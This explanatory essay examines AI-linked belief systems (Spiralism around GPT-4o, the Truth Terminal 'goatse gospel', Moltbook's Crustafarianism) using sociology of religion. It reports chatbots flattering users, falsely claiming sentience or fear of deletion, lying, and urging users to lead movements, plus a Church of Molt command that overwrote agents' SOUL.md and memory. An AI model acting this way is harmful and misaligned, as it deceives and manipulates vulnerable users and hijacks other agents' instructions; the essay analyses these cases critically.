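Much of Spiralism may have arisen separately in thousands of conversations with the same model, although it looks like a belief that passes from person to person. Lopez noticed that some users were upset to find their private insights on other people's accounts, and accused those people of copying or theft. This would happen if GPT-4o had given many strangers the same ideas. She later told The Verge that most cases had arisen without a seed. Similarly, when friends join a movement together, they may seem to have persuaded each other when they were all responding to the same influence.

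Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a May 2025 report on the company's own tests, provides evidence that models can arrive at such themes by themselves. When two copies of Claude talked to each other at length, they tended to drift towards discussing consciousness and using spiritual language, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into from different starting points. There was no user to flatter, so the drift doesn't require a human believer. Lopez thinks it is the same phenomenon as Spiralism. The themes are close, but two chatbots exchanging mystical remarks is very different from a chatbot recruiting a person, and other companies trained the models behind most of her cases.

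Lopez also tested the models herself. She asked several versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and 2025 the same question ten times each. According to Știrile ProTV, mentions of spirals rose steadily across the versions, to about ten times the original number. With only ten answers per version, the exact ratio is unreliable, but the rise fits her suspicion that OpenAI's updates were responsible. She also induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, three months before the first case she knows of, so it can't have learned the behaviour from Spiralists.

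The model could have learned the ingredients elsewhere. Another commenter on Lopez's essay had been posting AI-written passages on related themes since 2023, including one in which the older model Llama 2 broke off a story to describe what producing text was like. The commenter thinks models assemble such passages partly from fiction, including internet horror stories. If so, the seeds may contain very little of the doctrine. A different reader compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold but transmit hardly any information, because the other proteins could already fold that way.

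Spiralism could seem convincing to a user whose chatbot mentioned the Spiral and who then found thousands of strangers reporting the same thing. But *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response on a pseudonymous blog, points out that models share much of their training data, so matching vocabulary isn't independent evidence. The reports should count for little more than one, like several accusations that all come from the same operator. Unlike such accusations, these reports came from real people sincerely describing what their chatbots had written, which would have made it harder to notice that the reports weren't independent.

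### How many followers there were

Lopez estimated that Spiralism had reached roughly 10,000 cases at some point in 2025, on sites including Reddit, Discord and LinkedIn, according to TechRepublic. She put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million. If every case was a different person, that would be about one user in 19,000.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because Lopez could find only people who posted, not those who kept an awakened chatbot to themselves. It could be too high because one person can run several accounts, and some posters may have been playing along. She searched by hand, without AI, in case it sabotaged the results, so the essay rests largely on her judgement of which accounts belonged. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, had noticed the movement independently, but CivAI's write-up uses her terms, so it isn't an entirely separate check on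 her findings.

The 30% figure for projects has a similar problem. Believers who start a website or forum are much easier to find than those who don't, so the true share is probably lower. Even a small share would be unusual, though. In the petition experiments, a persuasive chatbot got people to do things that took seconds or minutes, while some Spiralists spent months writing, posting and running forums without pay.

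### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

The great majority of the cases that Lopez found began with GPT-4o, so its withdrawal offers some evidence of how much the movement depended on it. OpenAI withdrew the model on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many people in these communities grieved as if a friend or lover had died. OpenAI restored the model within days, after users campaigned for it, but many of them suspected that it had come back weaker. Lopez still saw the movement cool noticeably that month. Some users went back to posting about their old interests, with less and less AI writing mixed in. People had also been leaving before the withdrawal, most often because the chatbot had told them too blatant a lie.

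OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026. Users begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the model, and the hosts received thousands of messages about it during a live interview with him, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". Most of the users who campaigned for GPT-4o had no known connection with Spiralism, which shows that people can defend an AI fiercely without sharing a doctrine about it.

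Posts about Spiralism fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, TechRepublic reports, citing The Verge. The drop is weak evidence that people lost faith, because the AI had been writing most of the posts, and removing the model would have reduced their number even if nobody had changed their mind. The novelty may also have been wearing off, and no comparable group kept GPT-4o, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop the retirement caused.

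About half of the accounts that Lopez originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject in 2026. That is high compared with the persuasion experiments, where most of the AI's effect on political opinions had faded after about ten months, but the two results measure very different things. Lopez chose accounts that were already devoted to the subject, and their owners could keep talking to chatbots the whole time. An owner can also stop posting and still believe.

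Some followers used spores to move their personas to Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek. Newer models can still produce the behaviour under some conditions, but it is hard to say how readily. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial users, used spiral themes in one of its 14 conversation starters. It found that GPT-5's behaviour through the developer interface reversed completely between August and October 2025 without any announcement. The same model could also behave quite differently in the ordinary chat window. Tests of today's models therefore can't reconstruct what users encountered in April 2025.

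### Individual delusion and group belief

News coverage often confuses Spiralism with "AI psychosis", in which a person loses touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. Researchers add to the confusion by calling such an episode a "delusional spiral", but the phrase describes how the conversation escalates and is unrelated to the spiral symbol. KQED lists other labels for these episodes, including "AI-induced religious mania".

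A delusion is a symptom in which one person firmly holds a belief despite clear evidence against it. Psychiatrists have traditionally not counted beliefs shared by a person's religion or culture as delusions, however odd they seem to outsiders. A group belief depends on people who teach it, repeat it and approve of those who hold it. Someone in good mental health can join a group whose beliefs are false.

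The research on harm mostly concerns individuals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations from 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many of whom came from a support group. Messages that misrepresented the chatbot as sentient tended to appear close to messages that affirmed a relationship with the user. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* draws on interviews with nine people, who had often begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or an intense collaboration. Both groups are small, and researchers chose them because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often Spiralists or chatbot users in general come to harm.

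A commenter on Lopez's essay described having an episode from April to late June 2025. They hardly slept or ate, felt invincible, and developed with the AI what they later called a basically impossible theory of physics. The chatbot used typical Spiralist vocabulary, but the theory was the commenter's own. Lopez thought "mania" was a better word than "psychosis" for the typical case, and said she would like a psychiatrist's opinion. It isn't clear that AI causes such episodes in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, told Scientific American that AI can trigger a person's decline but doesn't create the biological conditions for it (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*).

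Lopez at first thought the psychosis cases were the most visible part of a larger phenomenon, but later decided they were a related but distinct one. Many of the cases she saw looked fairly benign, and the outcomes ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She tried to write that most cases were harmless but found she couldn't honestly say so.

A shared belief and a person's manic episode can reinforce each other. A forum of believers gives a person in a manic episode an audience and a reason to ignore worried relatives. That person may also write more, and with more conviction, than anyone else on the forum. A doctor would still need to ask about the person's sleep, safety and grip on reality, however many people share the belief.

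### Whether Spiralism is a cult

People who call Spiralism a cult can point to its recruitment. According to Lopez, the chatbot urged its user to build a community that would guide others to the Spiral, with the user as its spiritual leader. Many users did. They took titles, adopted a private vocabulary, lost interest in their former hobbies and campaigned to save the model. One account told readers they were "the lucid ones in a world full of fear", a common way of presenting outsiders' doubts as a sign of believers' insight.

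But no person or organization runs Spiralism. IBTimes UK's *Has AI Just Sparked a New Digital Cult?* reports that Lopez herself has reservations about the word "cult", because the AIs don't coordinate with one another and the users organize themselves. Nobody sets an official doctrine, collects dues or expels dissenters. The chatbots' flattery may even have prevented a hierarchy from forming. The account that praised its readers as lucid also told them that everyone who posted there was a leader, which left no followers to take orders.

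The psychiatrist Joe Pierre doubts that Spiralism is a real religion or cult. He considers it a modern case of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human qualities to a computer that communicates like a person. He thinks users put nonsense into a language model and get nonsense back, according to Dagens PS's *Spiralism*. This accounts well for a single conversation, but less well for why people then founded forums, learned each other's vocabulary and kept posting for a year.

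"Belief system" describes Spiralism better than "cult" does, because a belief system requires links between beliefs but doesn't require a leader. In Spiralism the links are unusually easy to follow. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious has a reason to think that it deserves rights, to preserve its persona and to tell other people. Opinions on taxes and abortion have no such connection. Nobody has measured these links among Spiralists, however. Lopez wasn't sure how much of a shared ideology there was beyond similar themes, and some participants regarded their conversations as philosophical rather than religious. Researchers could ask a few hundred followers about AI consciousness, AI rights and the Spiral, and check whether one answer predicts the others, as Converse did with American voters.

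## Religions written by AI agents

Spiralism took shape across thousands of separate conversations, but two other AI religions have a written doctrine and a known starting date. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, began preaching a mock gospel in 2024. Crustafarianism appeared in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

A religion written by AI agents can pass through four stages: a model writes a doctrine, other agents repeat it, people pay attention to it, and people live by it. A model can write a doctrine in seconds, so the text is little evidence that anyone will follow it. People live by a doctrine when they change their behavior because of it, for example by keeping its rituals or giving up something it forbids.

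### Truth Terminal

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a website design consultant from New Zealand, launched Infinite Backrooms, a website where two copies of Claude Opus talked to each other endlessly. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of the events on LessWrong, a script told both copies to let their imagination run free and assured them that they were safe. Ayrey also raised the temperature setting, which made the model pick unlikely words more often. According to a correction on the page, he gave Claude long, strange prompts and did not retrain it.

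Some of the conversations turned into cult-like celebrations of "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early internet. According to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey says the two Claudes invented this religion. But he picked those conversations from an endless stream because they interested him. If one conversation in a thousand turned religious, someone who read several thousand would find a few, and the public would see only those.

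Ayrey then did much of the work of turning the joke into a doctrine. In April, he and another copy of Claude published a mock research paper about it, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. He fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations, and in June he connected the new model, Truth Terminal, to X.

The account didn't mention goatse for its first three weeks. On 5 July it posted that it was switching to the forum 4chan for new information, and within three days it was posting about goatse, which soon became its declared mission. The LessWrong reconstruction compares this to a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A simpler explanation is that the subject was likely to come up eventually, because Ayrey had trained the model on the gospel.

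Outsiders can't tell how many of the posts Ayrey influenced. He has the account's log-ins, according to the Daily Dot, and he acknowledged curating its public announcements, according to Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*.

### Donors, traders and believers

In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin, which went to Ayrey's crypto wallet. The LessWrong reconstruction describes this as a donation to promote the religion. But Andreessen had asked the bot what it would do with money, and Know Your Meme reports that it said it would spend the money on computing, upgrades and a Discord server with paid human helpers. The gift is better evidence that he was curious about the bot than that he believed in the religion.

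The crypto token came three months later. On 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called "Goatseus Maximus". About an hour later, an X user sent the bot a link to a new token with almost the same name, GOAT. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and 12 minutes later it posted that it did. According to DL News, an anonymous person created GOAT, so the bot inspired and advertised the token but did not make it.

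Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported that GOAT's market capitalization soon approached $300 million. It later passed $1 billion. Market capitalization is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so buyers may have spent far less in total than these figures.

People could buy the token without believing in the gospel, because someone who hopes to resell a joke token at a profit only has to believe that other people will buy it. The Blockworks writer who covered the token's rise was "not really a believer". The research firm Delphi Digital used mock-religious language to promote it in *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT*. When Truth Terminal briefly endorsed Russell, an unrelated token, Russell's price rose by 30% within hours, which suggests that traders were following the bot's recommendations more than its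 doctrine.

The bot reported 8,500 followers around the time of Andreessen's gift. By the following March it had about a quarter of a million, according to Solana in *Slop World*. Following an account takes almost no effort, and many people probably followed this one because it was funny. The gospel attracted much attention and money, but none of these reports describes anyone living by it. It hardly spread between agents either, since the model that preached it had learned it from Ayrey's training data.

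### What Crustafarianism taught

Matt Schlicht, a tech entrepreneur, opened Moltbook in late January 2026. He wanted his own bot to do something other than answer emails, according to NPR (2026). Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. The agent's owner can describe its character in a file called SOUL.md.

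On 29 January, an account announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. According to ForkLog, an X user wrote the next day that their agent had designed the faith, written its theology and built its website while they slept, and that they woke up to 43 prophets. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* instead credits an agent called RenBot, which posted a scripture called the Book of Molt.

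The doctrine concerns memory. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and software often removes older text when the window fills up. The Book of Molt describes this loss as a kind of death. The remedy is to molt as a lobster does, shedding stale information and keeping what is true. The doctrine's five tenets include "memory is sacred" and "the shell is mutable", meaning that agents should record everything and welcome change.

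The religion's parts fit together well, because an agent that regards lost memory as death has a reason to save what it learns. But OpenClaw agents already save their memories to files, so much of the religion is good maintenance. New Humanist finds many rules of best practice in it but no real moral code. The lobster theme has an obvious source in OpenClaw's earlier names, Clawd and Moltbot.

### How other agents joined

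An agent could join the Church of Molt by running an installation command from its website. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind Viruses* that this command overwrote the agent's SOUL.md file and its memory with versions containing the gospel. This is closer to installing software than to converting someone, because the agent behaves differently once its instructions change, whether or not any argument for the religion would have persuaded it.

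Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026 for ideas that agents had passed on to one another. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts wrote most of the posts, and posting soon died out when those accounts stopped. Crustafarianism was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a short time after that agent slowed down.

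Other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing the installation command. The religion was also famous among people, so some owners may have read about it and signed up their agents. The rough keyword search could have missed subtler ways of spreading the faith, but it found little sign that agents taught the doctrine to others who then taught it in turn.

### How much people steered the agents

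In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many accounts were running by themselves. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. An account with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.4. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

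These percentages are rough, because an agent can wake up without posting. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its wake-ups, its CoV will be about √(1 − *p*), so it would have to post on more than 75% of them to count as autonomous. Skipping posts can't by itself raise the CoV above 1, so it doesn't explain the human-influenced accounts. A spam script that a person sets to post at perfectly even intervals could also be wrongly counted as autonomous. Accounts in the autonomous group typically posted 11.3 times a day, although an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day.

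Li tested the method mainly by examining posts made after a security breach took Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the breach, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, as one would expect if their owners were actively involved. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting over the next few days to automatic agents returning before their owners did, which contradicts that explanation.

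Li concludes that a person was probably behind the Church of Molt, because the account that opened it posted at irregular intervals and the religion's share of posts fell from 0.51% before the breach to 0.18% after it. The timing supports this conclusion, but the fall is weak evidence. Use of the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's instructions had encouraged, fell even more steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%. The novelty of a lobster religion may also have worn off within a week.

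The timing of posts can't show what people told their agents beforehand. An agent whose SOUL.md file described a lobster prophet could preach on a regular schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) finds that owners' files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners probably give their agents more freedom than others. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Moltbook users said they chose the material, direction and constraints but didn't control each post.

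The Moltbook breach exposed a flaw that let people post directly as any agent, so people might have written some of the religious posts themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) overlooks this human influence and treats the site as a society with no human users in the loop. Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Melbourne, called the site "amazing performative art" and doubted that bots had founded a religion entirely of their own accord, according to Refresher's *Chatbots Have Created Their Own Religion*.

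### Counting the followers

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within days of opening. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, roughly 88 agents each, and that nothing prevented one person from registering agents in an automated loop. Most of these agents were also silent. Li collected every public post and some of the comments from the first two weeks, and found 55,932 authors. The site's own total had grown to 2,852,409 agents by 3 March, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026).

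New Humanist reported in June 2026 that the Church of Molt's website claimed 1,061 adherents. Because one person can run many agents, this count of agents doesn't show how many people are involved. If each person ran 88 agents, there would be only about 12 people, though the real ratio is unknown and could be much lower. In April, an X user had claimed "over 10000 strong believers" in a post that HuffPost Greece reproduced, but the user was promoting the church's token, CRUST, and so had a reason to exaggerate.

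The clearest known activity among human followers is trading CRUST. The token's page on DEX Screener advertises the religion's press coverage and more than 1,000 verses of scripture. As with GOAT, buyers can profit without following the religion's tenets. Crustafarianism reached a huge audience, but few agents passed it on, and none of these reports describes a person who practises it. Some of its rituals, such as relinking and compressing, would make little sense for a human.

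### Whether anyone planned the doctrines

Both religions recombine things that people had already written. Truth Terminal's gospel mixes an old internet joke with talk of a technological singularity, and the Book of Molt describes software in the style of the King James Bible. People also set up the agents and publicized the results, so one could say they used language models as ghostwriters.

Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) reports that researchers studying odd behaviour in ChatGPT found that certain inputs led it to write about Leilan, a video game character, as a mother goddess. Leilan attracted devotees, and speculators had a Leilan token by late 2024. Beth Singler of the University of Zurich said that online forums interested in such ideas tend to repeat inherited religious patterns.

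But borrowing doesn't show that anyone planned the result, since human founders borrow from older religions too. If Ayrey's account is right, the goatse religion came out of a conversation in which nobody had asked for a religion, much as spiritual talk did in Anthropic's tests of Claude. New Humanist cites a study by Stefan Szeider in which agents without a task settled into three patterns of behaviour, two of which involved examining themselves. Such themes could provide material for a doctrine, but it would be shared only if other agents adopted it.

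*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes on Moltbook within days of its launch, but does not establish whether prompts, spontaneous coordination or both produced them. It also classifies phrases such as "eternal prompt, amen" as Crustafarian, although they have no obvious link to molting, so it may be grouping several separate jokes or religions into one faith.

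In the most likely account of Truth Terminal, two models produced an idea that probably nobody had planned, and Ayrey then selected it, wrote it up and trained another model to promote it. Human direction seems more likely for Crustafarianism, but nobody can tell how much of the theology the founding agent's owner suggested without seeing the agent's prompts and SOUL.md file.

An experiment could distinguish between the two readings better than Moltbook can. Researchers could start several isolated networks of agents with no religious instructions, publish every prompt, and see whether a doctrine appeared and outlasted the agent that first wrote it. If every network produced much the same doctrine, it probably came from the models' training, while a different doctrine in each would be better evidence that the agents' interactions had shaped it.

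## What a lasting belief system requires, and which parts a machine has supplied

A language model can write a doctrine in seconds, but doctrine only partly explains why some movements last for generations. Members also have to recruit others, stay when belonging becomes difficult, and carry on after the founder has gone. Sociologists and psychologists have studied these conditions in human movements, mostly ones that lasted long enough to attract attention. Their findings describe what these groups tend to have in common, but a new movement might not need all of it.

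### A doctrine people can follow and remember

For *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) observed the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. The group's doctrine left very little unexplained. It accounted for the whole of human history, gave a hidden meaning to lives that had seemed aimless, and promised that the world would return to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967.

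Yet people joined before the doctrine made sense to them. Miss Lee, as Lofland and Stark call the missionary who brought it to America, remembered feeling at home among Moon's followers while she still could not agree with their message. One of her converts was still raising objections weeks after he had turned his life over to her, and she answered them one by one. Coherence probably did more to keep these people than to attract them. It may also matter more in teachers than in followers, since Converse thought most people receive their beliefs as packages and often never learn why the parts belong together.

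Crustafarianism's written tenets are coherent because they follow from the idea that losing memory is a kind of death. Spiralism is less coherent, and its followers use the same words to mean different things. A chatbot can also keep answering objections for as long as someone raises them, as Miss Lee did for her doubting convert, and this may contribute more than writing the scripture.

A doctrine also has to survive retelling. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argued that successful religious ideas are mostly ordinary but break one or two expectations. A statue that hears prayers is easy to remember because it is otherwise a normal statue. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues found support for this in the Grimm brothers' folk tales, where the famous stories mostly had two or three such oddities and the forgotten ones often had fewer or more.

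Critics of this theory point out that Mickey Mouse, a talking animal, fits the pattern perfectly but nobody worships him, so an idea can be memorable without being believable. A secretly conscious chatbot also fits the pattern, since it is a familiar tool with a mind added. Truth Terminal's shock image was certainly hard to forget, but people had made it long before any chatbot preached about it. Nobody has tested what the followers of these AI religions remember, and they have less need to remember the doctrine if they can ask a chatbot to repeat it.

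### Friends before beliefs

Lofland and Stark list seven conditions for conversion. The people who joined had long been under strain, tended to see their problems in religious terms, and were already searching among religions. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town or a failure at college. They then formed a close bond with a member and had no outside ties strong enough to hold them back. These six conditions produced what Lofland and Stark call verbal converts, who sincerely professed the belief but did little for the cause. People became total converts only after daily or even hourly contact with committed members.

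One student's experience shows how much personal ties mattered. He had begun to accept the doctrine as he grew close to Miss Lee and another member, but his new wife was embarrassed by the group. One night he arrived in tears and said he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. He lost the last of his belief only months later.

Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, says it is close to a law that successful religious groups recruit through social ties. The best-known figures come from a 1980 study of Mormon missionaries by Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. According to *Networks and Religion* (2014), a blog post with the same main title, the missionaries succeeded with 0.1% of the people they approached door to door, 7% to 8% of those referred to them, and nearly 50% of those they met in a Mormon's home. Part of that difference is selection, because people who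 agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are usually interested already.

Other parts of the seven-step model have held up less well. Snow and Phillips tested it in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980) on Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members did not live together. In 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, members recalled an average of three personal problems each from before they joined. This seems to support the idea that converts are under strain, but the study had no comparison group, and such problems were common among American adults. In a 1957 survey, 41% reported marital problems and 75% reported problems raising their children. Converts may also learn to describe their past as unhappy. Snow and Phillips concluded that only the bond with members and the intensive contact were essential. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies in *What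 Have We Learned from Process Models* and also rejected several of the conditions.

Recruitment through personal ties also has exceptions. Everton mentions the Hare Krishnas, who required members to cut their outside ties, which left members with no outside friends to recruit. In *Sects & Stats*, Lewis (2014) presents data on several new religions in which personal networks were not always the main point of first contact, and argues that the pattern changes as a movement develops. A movement could therefore begin among strangers online and later come to depend on friendships.

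The reported Spiralist cases closely follow the order Lofland and Stark described. Users grew attached to a chatbot and only afterwards came to accept what it wrote about itself. But a chatbot has no relatives or coworkers to recruit in turn. Most cases seem to have arisen separately, and users met other believers later, in forums. Traders brought one another to Truth Terminal's token, and agents joined the Church of Molt by running a command, so neither case shows people bringing their friends into a faith.

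### How recruitment and departures add up

A small difference between the number of people who join and the number who leave has a large effect over time. If *r* is the number of recruits per member each year and *d* is the share of members who leave, then:

members after *t* years = members now × (1 + *r* − *d*)ᵗ

If a movement recruits 10 people a year for every 100 members and loses 6, its membership grows by 4% a year and is about 48% higher after ten years (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48). If it loses 12 instead, its membership shrinks by 2% a year and is about 18% lower after ten years (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

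Preaching to strangers rarely brings in enough converts to sustain a group on its own. *Long-shot door-to-door evangelism* (2009), a sociologist's blog post about research by Stark and the economist Laurence Iannaccone, reports that a dedicated Jehovah's Witness has about a 95% chance of converting nobody in a given year. A hundred such people would gain about five converts a year, so their group would shrink if it lost six members a year. Births can make up the difference. Stark counts birth rates among the reasons for Mormon growth, along with volunteer missionaries and a doctrine that builds on converts' earlier faith. The Shakers, who were celibate, had to replace every member by recruitment and have almost died out.

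Some movements grow much faster for a while. Nichiren Shoshu of America claimed fewer than 500 followers in 1960 and more than 200,000 by the time Snow and Phillips wrote about it in 1980. If those figures are right, it grew by about 35% a year. But the figures are the movement's own and include people with very different levels of commitment.

Whether people leave also seems to depend on their ties. In a group that expected the end of the world, described by Everton and also studied by Stark and Bainbridge, 14% of the leaders' close relatives left, compared with 25% of people connected to the leaders through those relatives and two-thirds of people with no family in the group. Relatives may have been more convinced to begin with, but they also had more to lose. Departures can also cause others to leave. When the first white members left an interracial church in Seattle, the rest felt more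 like outsiders, and within three years fewer than ten remained.

The arithmetic is different when a chatbot does the recruiting. A human movement can grow faster as it gets larger, because each new member can recruit. A chatbot's recruits arrive at a rate that depends on how many people use it, however many believers already exist. If it brings in *R* people a year and a share *d* leaves, membership levels off:

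ceiling = *R* ÷ *d*

If a movement gains 1,000 recruits a year and loses half its members annually, it stops growing at 2,000. If it lost only 12% a year, it would reach about 8,300. If the chatbot then disappeared and nobody else recruited, after three years the first movement would have 250 members and the second about 5,700. An AI that converts people easily could end up with fewer lasting members than a less persuasive recruiter whose converts stay. No one has measured Spiralism's recruitment or departure rate. The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect a high departure rate *d*, since most of AI's effect on political opinions faded within ten months, but people can lose an opinion more easily than they can leave friends.

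### Sacrifice

Many lasting groups ask a great deal of their members, which is puzzling because heavy demands should put people off. Iannaccone's 1994 article *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* argues that these demands strengthen a church by deterring free riders, who enjoy the services but contribute little. Members of a congregation benefit from one another's enthusiasm, so free riders make belonging less rewarding for everyone.

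Suppose a group has 100 members, of whom 60 each give it ten hours a month and 40 give one hour, an average of 6.4. The group then adopts a demanding rule, and 35 of the one-hour members leave, along with five of the ten-hour members. The average rises to about 9.3 hours, though no one is working harder. The total falls from 640 hours to 555, so strictness does not make a group stronger in every sense. It could still help the group if the livelier membership attracted committed newcomers.

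Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a related theory, that making a sacrifice shows other members that a person is sincere and can be trusted to cooperate. They recorded the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed. Religious communes that demanded greater sacrifices, such as giving up meat or alcohol, lasted longer, but secular ones did not. Long-lived communes may have had more rules simply because they had more time to add them.

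Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, examined 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they accounted for other factors. Larger and older communes, and those that owned their land, did better. Religious communes that lasted may therefore have survived because of advantages such as land rather than faith. But the study doesn't settle whether demanding sacrifice helps a commune last, because a commune can be religious without demanding much, and members' sacrifices, such as handing over their savings, could have paid for the land.

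Spiralists have sacrificed time, in some cases months of unpaid writing and moderating. But no group required this for membership, so half-hearted members had no reason to leave. Buying GOAT or CRUST tokens was not a comparable sacrifice, because buyers could hope for a profit. Spiralists also met on Reddit and Discord, whose owners could close a forum at any time.

The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes Stark and Bainbridge's three types of "cult", used here as a technical term for a new kind of religious group. An audience cult has almost no organization because its followers commit so little, a client cult sells services to customers, and a cult movement tries to meet all its members' spiritual needs. Truth Terminal and Crustafarianism had audiences. Some Spiralists were much more committed, but they never had an organization that could look after them as a cult movement does.

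### People whose actions prove belief

People can easily say things they don't believe, so listeners look at what a speaker does. If a stranger says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it, eating it is better evidence than the statement. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich applied this idea to religion in 2009. He calls an action a credibility-enhancing display if it would demand too much of someone who did not hold the belief; martyrdom is the extreme case. His earlier manuscript, *Evolution of Costly Displays*, gives firewalking, ritual scarring and animal sacrifice as examples of demanding rituals that accompany deep commitment.

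Henrich's theory offers an answer to the Mickey Mouse objection, because nobody sees adults giving up their careers for Mickey Mouse. But he explored its predictions using existing historical and ethnographic evidence, in which it is hard to separate the effect of a display from the effects of everything else that devout people pass on. Some preachers also keep large followings while living in luxury. Members' own sacrifices may make up for a leader who makes none. Newcomers to Moon's American group, for example, could see other members handing over their wages and sharing flats.

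A chatbot can write that it is suffering or afraid of deletion, but users can't see it give up anything by writing this. Even giving away money would prove little unless people knew that the AI controlled the money and had some other use for it. The donation Truth Terminal received went to its creator's wallet. In Spiralism, the visible sacrifices came from people. When someone abandons their hobbies to speak for a chatbot, other users see that person give something up, even though the chatbot never did.

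### After a failed prediction

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, committed members kept their faith and began recruiting more actively. The book introduced many readers to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events. According to the theory, winning converts relieves the discomfort because each new believer makes the belief seem more credible.

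*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before the deadline. A magazine had printed its prediction, members were planning a book, and the researchers' notes describe a vigorous attempt to win over five visiting teenagers. By Christmas Day, one of the paid observers could see no recruitment. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the group dissolved. She went on teaching for decades under another name, but none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

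The researchers also helped produce what they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night of the failure he acted out a crisis of faith, then came back into the house and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message explaining that the group's goodness had averted the flood. She had earlier taken two observers' invented stories as independent confirmation of her beliefs. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their assistants were a third of the group. Schroeder and colleagues fear that AI swarms will create the same kind of false agreement.

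The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. Martin and her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, became more committed to UFO beliefs in general, and Gulyas doubts that the study's flaws seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Both he and Kelly can be right, since Martin's group did not last but belief in alien contact did, partly because a much larger UFO subculture already shared it.

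Researchers also disagree about what usually happens to such groups. Dawson (1999) reviewed the evidence and concluded that many survive a failed prophecy. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) argues that they most often collapse, and that scholars have been misled because groups that survive are easier to find and study. It also argues that groups do better when their prophecy comes from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, than when it comes from a leader's own revelations.

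Moon's followers are a counterexample. They expected the Garden of Eden to return in 1967, and it did not, but in 1980 Snow and Phillips still described the Unification Church as an active movement with the same goal. Its members had friends, homes and work in the movement, and the date was only one part of what they believed.

None of the AI religions has faced a comparable test, because there is no record of followers staking their faith on a dated public prediction. The closest evidence is that some people left Spiralism after their chatbot told them too blatant a lie. An awakened chatbot is also the kind of new authority that fares badly in Kelly's account. It could generate an excuse for a failed prediction within seconds, but thousands of chatbots might each generate a different one.

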